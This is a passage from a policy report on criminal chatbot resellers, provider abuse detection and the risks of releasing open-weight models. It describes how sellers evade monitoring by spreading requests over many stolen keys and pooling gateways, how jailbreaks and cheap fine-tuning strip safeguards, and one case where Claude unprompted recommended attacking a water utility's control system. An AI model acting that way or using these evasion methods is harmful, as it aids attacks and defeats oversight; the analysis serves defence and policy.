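A lawsuit is much slower than a ban. Microsoft filed its case five months after discovering the abuse, and a court in Virginia has little power over someone in Iran. But a lawsuit can publicly identify a seller, and his identity is harder to replace than a key. Being named seems to have been enough to make Morais close the original WormGPT.

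### What each company can see

A service like Kriminal depends on several companies, and each sees a different part of it.

| Party | What it sees | What it usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The prompts it answers and the account that pays | The buyer's identity, and requests sent to other providers |
| Intermediary | Requests from many customers to many models | Who is using a customer's chatbot |
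| Network company | Traffic to and from the website | What the traffic is for |
| Payment firm | A transfer to the seller | What the buyer received |
| Owner of a stolen key | Unexpected use and charges | Who sent the requests |

ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is resilient because no single company can act on the whole operation. Removing it would take "a dozen separate abuse-desk tickets", each about one part of the operation.

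That is true of removing the whole service, but ThreatDown understates what the main AI provider can do. xAI receives the full text of every message that Kriminal sends to Grok, along with a system prompt that contains Kriminal's name. It could search for that name without help from the payment firm or the network company. If it then closed the account, customers would lose the model that handles all ordinary chats, at least until the seller found another way to access it.

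A provider can search only the prompts it receives and keeps. Some business customers have agreements that stop the provider from storing their prompts. When a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may never see the requests, so the cloud company has to look for abuse. In some of the cases David summarises, thieves used Amazon's Bedrock, which offers models from several developers.

### Why a single account can look innocent

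Suppose a provider's filter flags 5 percent of a criminal reseller's requests and 0.05 percent of an ordinary customer's (these rates are illustrative, not measured). Over 1,000 requests, the reseller averages 50 flags and the ordinary customer averages 0.5, an obvious difference if each has one account.

If the reseller spreads the same 1,000 requests over 100 keys, with ten requests on each, each key gets 0.5 flags on average, the same as the ordinary customer.

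If the provider suspends any account that gets three flags, it will almost certainly catch the reseller who uses one key, but it will catch only about one key belonging to the reseller who uses 100. If the flags occur independently, the same rule will also suspend about 1.4 percent of ordinary customers who send 1,000 requests each. Suspending accounts after a single flag would catch about 40 of the 100 keys, but it would also suspend 39 percent of those customers.

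Comparing the share of requests flagged, instead of the number of flags, is unreliable with only ten requests, since one flag could easily be a mistake. Misuse of a stolen key is even harder to detect, because the owner may be using it too. If a company's staff send 10,000 ordinary requests with the same key, they will produce about five flags, and the reseller will add only 0.5 on average, too few to stand out.

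If the provider can tell that the 100 keys belong together, it can add up their flags. The group will have about 50 flags, compared with 0.5 for 100 unrelated ordinary accounts that send the same number of requests. The provider therefore needs to link the accounts as well as check what each one sends.

Spreading requests this thinly is also inconvenient for the reseller. At ten messages per key, Kriminal's claimed 18,400 messages would need 1,840 keys. A seller who opens his own accounts would need a lot of phone numbers and payment cards, though this would be less of a problem for one who buys from a large mixer.

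### How providers link accounts, and how sellers avoid it

Accounts opened by one person may share a payment card, a phone number or a network address. Keys stolen from different companies have different owners and cards, but a seller may send all requests from the same server with the same jailbreak. A provider could search for other accounts that use a known criminal system prompt, even if the seller has changed a few words.

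In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group recommended that providers analyse network data associated with gateways that combine many accounts. It said such data helped its work against abusers, but gave no figures for how many accounts the method finds or how often it links accounts by mistake.

The same report describes software that makes it harder to link accounts. A gateway can divide requests among many accounts, so that no account shows the full pattern of use. Anti-detect browsers disguise the details that websites use to recognise a computer. Google found a second hacking group linked to China using gateways that pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If a seller did the same, even a provider that linked all its own accounts perfectly would see only its share of the requests.

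Linking accounts can also implicate innocent people. Students at one university may share a network address, and thousands of strangers may use the same privacy service. Lawful customers of an intermediary may all appear to come from its servers. A shared address is therefore a good reason to investigate a group of accounts, but not enough to justify closing them all.

### Did banning Xanthorox's accounts work?

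In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had disabled all the accounts it had identified as Xanthorox's, along with the seller's projects in AI Studio, Google's website for developers who use Gemini. It did not say whether the chatbot stopped working.

Xanthorox either survived the ban or returned after it. ThreatDown examined its website for a report published in July, and the seller was still offering Forescout a coding version in 2026. A working website doesn't prove that the chatbot worked, however, and neither company established which model answered customers after the ban. The seller could have opened new Google accounts, moved to another provider or switched to an open-weight model. Google had already found that Xanthorox used several companies' products, so the ban may never have taken the whole service offline.

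The seller may still have lost money and customers because of the ban. He would have had to replace the accounts, and a jailbreak written for Gemini might not work on another model. To judge whether a ban like this works, researchers would need to know how long customers went without answers and whether the replacement model was worse. They could find out by testing the chatbot regularly before and after a provider acts.

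OpenAI's retirement of its Davinci models did more lasting damage to the services that used them, because it affected every account at once. A provider can't routinely withdraw a current model to stop a few criminals, but it can update the model or its filters for everyone.

### Filters and their limits

A classifier is a program that sorts requests or answers into categories, such as harmful and harmless. A provider can use one to block an answer immediately or to flag an account for review. Because it examines content, it can work whether the access key was stolen or paid for.

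Google's February report describes a case in which monitoring helped. A hacking group based in China used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Its activity triggered Gemini's safety systems, and the model did not comply when the group tried to make tools that broke Google's rules. Google then disabled the group's accounts and used what it learned to improve the model and its classifiers.

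Some harmful requests look ordinary. The same report describes HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini to write a short program that downloads and runs a file. Google thought the request was unlikely to look malicious out of context, since plenty of legitimate software also downloads and runs files. If the filter blocked every such request, it would obstruct programmers far more often than criminals.

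Agents add to the problem because they break an attack into small tasks. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on attackers who let several agents work together. Kidwai (2026), in *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, explains how one agent plans the attack while others look for exposed files, probe login pages and test password resets. A company's own security team might request any of these tasks, so the provider may need to examine the whole sequence to judge what the user is doing. It can't do that if the requests are spread across different accounts or providers.

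Filters also fail against some jailbreaks. ThreatDown quotes a major AI company, which SecureWorld identifies as Anthropic, as saying that perfect resistance is "not currently possible for any model provider". This is a reason not to rely on filters alone, but a filter that stops most attempts still forces sellers to rewrite their jailbreaks and disappoint their customers.

Closer monitoring reduces users' privacy. People send AI companies medical questions, confidential contracts and unpublished code. A classifier can check a request without a person reading it, but an investigator usually needs the text to understand why the classifier flagged it. Keeping prompts for longer would help investigators find a jailbreak that had gone unnoticed for months, but it would also leave more private material for a hacker to steal or a court to demand. A provider could reduce the risk by deleting most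 prompts quickly and keeping flagged ones for longer, with limits on who can read them.

### Identity checks and access for security researchers

A provider can ask customers to prove their identity before using its most capable models. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before giving them API access to some advanced models, and limited each document to one organisation every 90 days. A seller could still use one genuine document, but the limit would make it hard to open 100 accounts.

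Identity checks do much less against stolen keys, because a key stolen from a bank belongs to a real customer that would pass any reasonable check. Allan Juma of the security company ESET told Tredger that large telecoms companies and banks had become primary targets in South Africa, although he acknowledged that data from the country was limited. If providers make new accounts harder to open, thieves can charge more for existing ones.

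Strict identity checks also exclude honest people. Some lack an accepted document, and others, such as a journalist investigating a government, have good reasons not to give their name to an AI company. Providers could require the checks only for features that are especially useful for attacks, so that most customers would not have to identify themselves.

Verified access applies this idea to security work. The provider gives approved professionals a model that refuses fewer requests, while keeping the public version restrictive. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, the version for approved users answered nearly all advanced cybersecurity requests, while the public version answered almost none.

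The provider needs evidence of who the user is, because anyone can claim to be a professional. Google caught APT31, another hacking group based in China, telling Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out a testing tool. Cisco Talos found that such claims often work. Faking evidence for an approval process is harder than making a false claim in a prompt.

The main objection is that the provider will turn away some real researchers, such as independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them or students with no record of finding flaws. Without approval, they would get almost no help with advanced work from a model like the public Sol. A quick appeals process or temporary access limited to one project would reduce the harm.

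A stolen login for an approved account would also be worth much more than one for an ordinary account, so the provider has to keep monitoring approved users. It could require them to use a physical security key or connect only from registered computers. These checks would be reasonable for a few thousand professionals, even if they were too troublesome for every customer.

### What intermediaries and customers could do

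An intermediary that forwards requests for thousands of customers can look like a single customer to the provider. If one of them is a criminal reseller, the provider may have to choose between tolerating the abuse and blocking everyone. The intermediary could prevent this by attaching a permanent code to each customer's requests, without revealing the customer's name. The provider could then report the abuser's code to the intermediary, which could investigate that customer.

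A law could require all intermediaries to keep records, check large customers and respond to abuse reports within a set time. Some already keep the necessary records, as OpenRouter's response to Parikh's complaint showed. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

Illegal mixers would ignore these duties. Smaller lawful companies might struggle with the cost, which could leave the business to a few large ones. The rules would still be useful against sellers like Kriminal's, who use lawful suppliers because they are cheap and reliable. They would also help providers block intermediaries that refused to cooperate.

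Companies can make their own keys less valuable to thieves. Sugue lists Google's recommendations, which include spending caps, limits on which models a key can use, and phishing-resistant login checks. A company that never spends more than $1,000 a day on AI could set its cap at $2,000, which would prevent nearly all of a $100,000 daily loss. But a cap can interrupt the company's own work if demand rises suddenly.

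The cap should cover the whole organisation. Sugue describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside a victim's cloud while watching how much the bill rose. A limit on each account would have done little to stop this. Google also advises companies to treat it as a critical security incident when an AI service is activated without authorisation. This would alert companies that don't use AI and so have no normal AI spending for comparison.

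### Sharing warnings between companies

When a provider bans a seller, it could send other companies the system prompt, network addresses and payment details the seller used. Those companies could search their own records for matches before the seller moved to their services. This would partly solve the problem ThreatDown describes, because each company would learn something about activity it couldn't see itself.

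Outside researchers already share information with providers, as Trend Micro did with Google over Xanthorox. ThreatDown's findings gave xAI, OpenRouter and Tavily the name of a customer to look for. But researchers usually examine famous services, and sellers can learn from the published reports what exposed them. The Kriminal seller, for example, can easily remove the list of suppliers from his website's code.

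Direct sharing between companies could be faster and less public, but it could also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly identified a security researcher as a criminal, several others might close the researcher's accounts on the same day. Prompts can also contain private information about innocent people, including fraud victims. Companies could share the seller's fixed system prompt without customers' messages, and each could check its own evidence before banning anyone.

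The owners of stolen keys should be among the first to be warned. They can revoke the keys, look for other stolen credentials and check whether the thief created new accounts. If the provider blocks the requests without telling the owner, the thief may still have access to the owner's cloud account and be able to create another key.

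## What does the evidence imply for releasing open-weight models?

Publishing an open-weight model could help criminals avoid account bans, filters and shared warnings, which work only on those who depend on a provider. However, most of the sellers that investigators have exposed were renting commercial models.

### The case for release and its weak points

Criminal sellers mostly rent commercial models, even though they could download uncensored ones for free. This supports an argument for release, that publishing another open-weight model would add little harm because a lack of such models isn't what limits these sellers.

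Lin and colleagues' study of 2023, Ciancaglini and Sancho's review of 2025 and ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) provide good evidence that sellers of criminal chatbots mostly rent access to commercial models. But this evidence covers only people who advertise, and private use is hard to observe.

Some attackers use open models, as the NCSC reported in November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese testing tool with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes weights and also sells access through an API, so the model's name doesn't show whether the attacker downloaded it.

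Open-weight models could still matter to criminals even though sellers preferred commercial ones. Sellers rented commercial models because those models were better and the jailbreaks worked, and both could change. Forum members already complained that jailbreaks lasted only days, and GPT-6 Astra refused most requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests.

Price could also draw criminals to open-weight models. AISI calculated that one attempt to attack a practice network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same number of tokens cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

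One more release could add substantial harm, because the new model might be much better than existing ones. Nobody can reverse a release either, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. OpenAI stopped three criminal chatbots by retiring its Davinci models, but Meta could not have stopped FreedomGPT that way, since it ran on a modified Llama 2.

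### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models and older technology, such as web search. By this standard, an open model that writes phishing emails adds risk only if fraudsters can do more with it than they could with ChatGPT, an older open model or a ready-made template.

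*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk that releasing an open model would add. The assessor describes a specific threat, then works out the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The assessor then gathers evidence of what the release would add to that risk, judges how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

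For criminal chatbots, the threat might be a beginner who wants to steal passwords. The existing risk includes what that beginner can already do with jailbroken commercial models and programs shared on forums, and the existing defences include antivirus software and login checks. There is still no randomised trial like the one described earlier that includes the new model in the comparison.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that past studies of most kinds of misuse had not clearly assessed marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't assess it systematically.

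Measuring only marginal risk can also mislead when releases come in quick succession. Suppose developers publish five models in two years, each slightly better than the last. Each adds little to what is already available, but the fifth may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Assessors can avoid this mistake by also comparing each model with what criminals could do at a fixed earlier date.

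### How monitoring changes the harm of a release

The marginal risk of an open model depends partly on how well companies protect their closed ones. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a jailbroken commercial API is worth 10 points to a criminal when it works, and it works 80 percent of the time, for an average of 8 points. The best existing open model is worth 6 points, and a new one would be worth 7. The criminal would keep using the API, so releasing the new model would not help them.

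Now suppose the provider improves its monitoring and the API works only 50 percent of the time. The API then yields 5, so the criminal turns to open models. The existing one would give him 6 and the new one gives him 7, so the release adds 1.

| Share of time the API works | API yields | Best option without the release | Best option with the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 8 (API) | 8 (API) | 0 |
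| 65% | 6.5 | 6.5 (API) | 7 (new open model) | 0.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 (existing open model) | 7 (new open model) | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 6 (existing open model) | 7 (new open model) | 1 |

The best open model also limits what monitoring can achieve. Before the release, perfect monitoring would reduce the criminal's yield from 8 to 6. After the release, it would reduce the yield only to 7, because he could fall back on the new model. Each better open model therefore reduces what a provider gains from spending money on catching criminals.

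The example assumes that the criminal uses only one model. If he uses an open model whenever the API fails, the release helps him a little even when monitoring is weak. With the API working 80 percent of the time, he gets 9.2 points with the existing open model as a backup (8 + 0.2 × 6) and 9.4 with the new one. A criminal who fears a provider's logs might also already prefer an open model worth 6 to an API worth 8, and he would gain from the release whatever the provider did.

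Investigators have found that sellers mostly rent access to commercial models, as expected if monitoring is weak. That finding doesn't show how much a new open-weight model would help sellers once monitoring improves.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Real models don't have scores like these, but several groups have estimated how many months the best open models trail the best closed ones.

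The most recent estimate for hacking comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On three new practice networks, the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest practice network.

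AISI based its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a practice corporate network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has fewer practice networks than short tasks.

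The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of model ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used its general index, and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index of hacking ability.

| Published | Measure | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
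| May 2026 | General index | Best open models since January | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Practice corporate network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |
| December 2026 | Three new practice networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months until the weights were public | AISI |

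Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models on public test questions, even by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide.

The number of months by which open models lag behind closed ones doesn't show how much less they can do, because closed models improve unevenly. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it has measured, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A five-month lag leaves open models further behind when it includes a jump like that.

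The House Homeland Security Committee says it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's report that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which came out about five months earlier. Lee and Barry's index puts the same model six to seven months behind. Both findings could be true if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

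Many criminals also can't run the best open models at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 160 gigabytes of memory, five times as much as a high-end consumer graphics card has. Most criminals would have to rent hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies dedicated to hosting models know which models their customers use, so developers could work with them on monitoring. This protection is temporary, because smaller models keep improving. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

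### Fraud and advanced intrusion

The case for releasing open-weight models is fairly strong where the concern is phishing and common malware, because criminals can already get both from ordinary chatbots, existing open models and forums. A new model might make the work cheaper or more convenient, but withholding it would take little away from them.

A new open-weight model wouldn't need to match the best closed model to make criminals much more capable of advanced intrusion, which means finding new flaws, writing reliable exploits for well-protected software or carrying an attack through a whole network. Few criminals could do this before, and providers restrict the closed models that can. Suppose a closed model with safeguards is worth 1 point to a criminal, and so is the best existing open model. A new open model worth 7 points would then add 6.

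GLM-5.3 may be the first open-weight model to raise this problem seriously. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, and benefits when readers distrust open models. However, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

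When developers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this realistic attack with GLM-5.3, which turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026) reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that one of these exploits let an attacker's website take files from the computer of anyone who visited it.

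Lambert adds that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The attacker still has to get victims to visit the website and faces the same practical obstacles as the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied. But $1,000 is a low price for a working browser exploit, and a skilled group may already know how to carry out the rest of the attack.

Earlier in the autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more attacks but no sudden change in their severity, and noted that little seemed to have happened in the month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. Then, in October, researchers disclosed many serious flaws. Lambert still largely defends his view, but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word for a period of expensive repairs.

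Saxe was already worried about the older GLM-5.2 in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He expects privately run agents to help criminals with many stages of an attack, which could let a small team supervise several break-ins at once.

A quiet month is weak evidence for Lambert's original view, since attackers need time to build tools and victims may not notice a break-in for weeks. The October disclosures are weak evidence against it, because defenders also use AI to look for flaws. Investigators could provide better evidence by establishing which model attackers used and whether the attackers could have done the same with another one.

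Keeping models closed doesn't completely prevent such attacks either. ThreatDown describes a failed attack in early 2026 on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker had no background in industrial control systems and was using Claude for reconnaissance. Claude identified the utility's control interface and recommended attacking it, although the attacker had not asked it to look for one.

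Criminal chatbots provide little evidence about advanced intrusion, because nobody has shown that any of these services can do it. The habits of WormGPT's customers therefore don't show that publishing a much stronger hacking model is safe.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. For hacking, that threshold is probably too high. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models, but it may give criminals more help with hacking than they can get from those models with safeguards on. Developers should compare a new open model with what criminals can actually use.

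### What developers can do before release

A developer can't recall a model after publishing it, so any test or protection has to come before publication. The developer should alter the model as a criminal might and then test it, because a refusal from the original model shows little when anyone can remove its refusals.

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The altered model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and it was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss.

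Such a test can't show what others will achieve later with better methods. Zhipu says *GLM-5.3* uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. Its scores on exploitation tests more than doubled, and its hacking ability grew faster than Zhipu expected. A test of GLM-5.2 in June could therefore have underestimated what its base model could become by August. Few criminals could pay for that much training, but another company could do it and publish the result.

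Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text after filtering out information related to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, and the filtering did not harm their other abilities. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool might put it.

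Filtering would probably work less well against cybercrime. A model that can write and repair ordinary software already has much of the knowledge needed to write malware, and one that can write a business email can also write a phishing email.

Another approach is to train a model so that its safeguards survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported promising results, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then found that small changes to the attack could defeat such protections. A criminal can keep trying attacks on a private copy of the model without anyone noticing, and needs only one to work.

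Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. People who host the model themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Removing them isn't always necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again.

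In a staged release, the developer gives trusted users access before everyone else. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. Selected security partners took part in the testing. The delay gave defenders some warning, but two weeks is little time to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them.

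Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for much longer. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights could similarly delay release, but would have to keep the weights secure in the meantime. In 2023, Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked the weights online within days.

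None of these measures makes a dangerous model safe to publish. Testing a model after malicious fine-tuning is the most useful of them because it can show how much the model would add to what criminals already have. If it would add a lot, the developer can still decide not to publish it.

### Who wants open models, and who wants limits

Defenders have practical reasons to want open models. Zhipu argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools, not just a few companies with closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. A small team that fails a provider's approval process for security work could also use an open model to defend itself.

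Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this benefit was overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its defences. The objection also applies to closed tools, but a restricted release gives the hospital's software suppliers a head start.

Researchers need weights to study how models work and why safeguards fail. AISI uses them for some of its safety research. Published weights also let others repeat an experiment years later. Nobody can now rerun Lin and colleagues' tests on Davinci-003, because its weights were never published.

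Open models also protect privacy and competition, although the freedoms they give users benefit criminals too. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company, and a business can keep using it if the developer raises prices or withdraws its other products. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models let more people decide what a model should and shouldn't do.

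Companies on both sides have money at stake. Hugging Face and Zhipu benefit from open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned in August about open models with advanced hacking skills. AISI, which has no model to sell, acknowledges the benefits of open models but says that publishing one with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse.

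American legislators are mainly concerned about where the models come from. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that a House investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used Chinese models for tasks such as customer service and programming. The investigating committees fear that American companies will come to depend on these models, as some telephone companies did on Huawei's equipment. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

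The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim. The bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

These policies may reduce American companies' dependence on China, but they would do little about criminal chatbots. Criminals can ignore a ban on Chinese models, and an American model with the same abilities would be just as useful to them. If Congress wants to support American open models without helping attackers, it could require developers who receive public funding to test their models after malicious fine-tuning.

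The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain frontier models before release. According to The Next Web, it covers closed models but reportedly not open ones, although developers can withdraw only closed models after release.
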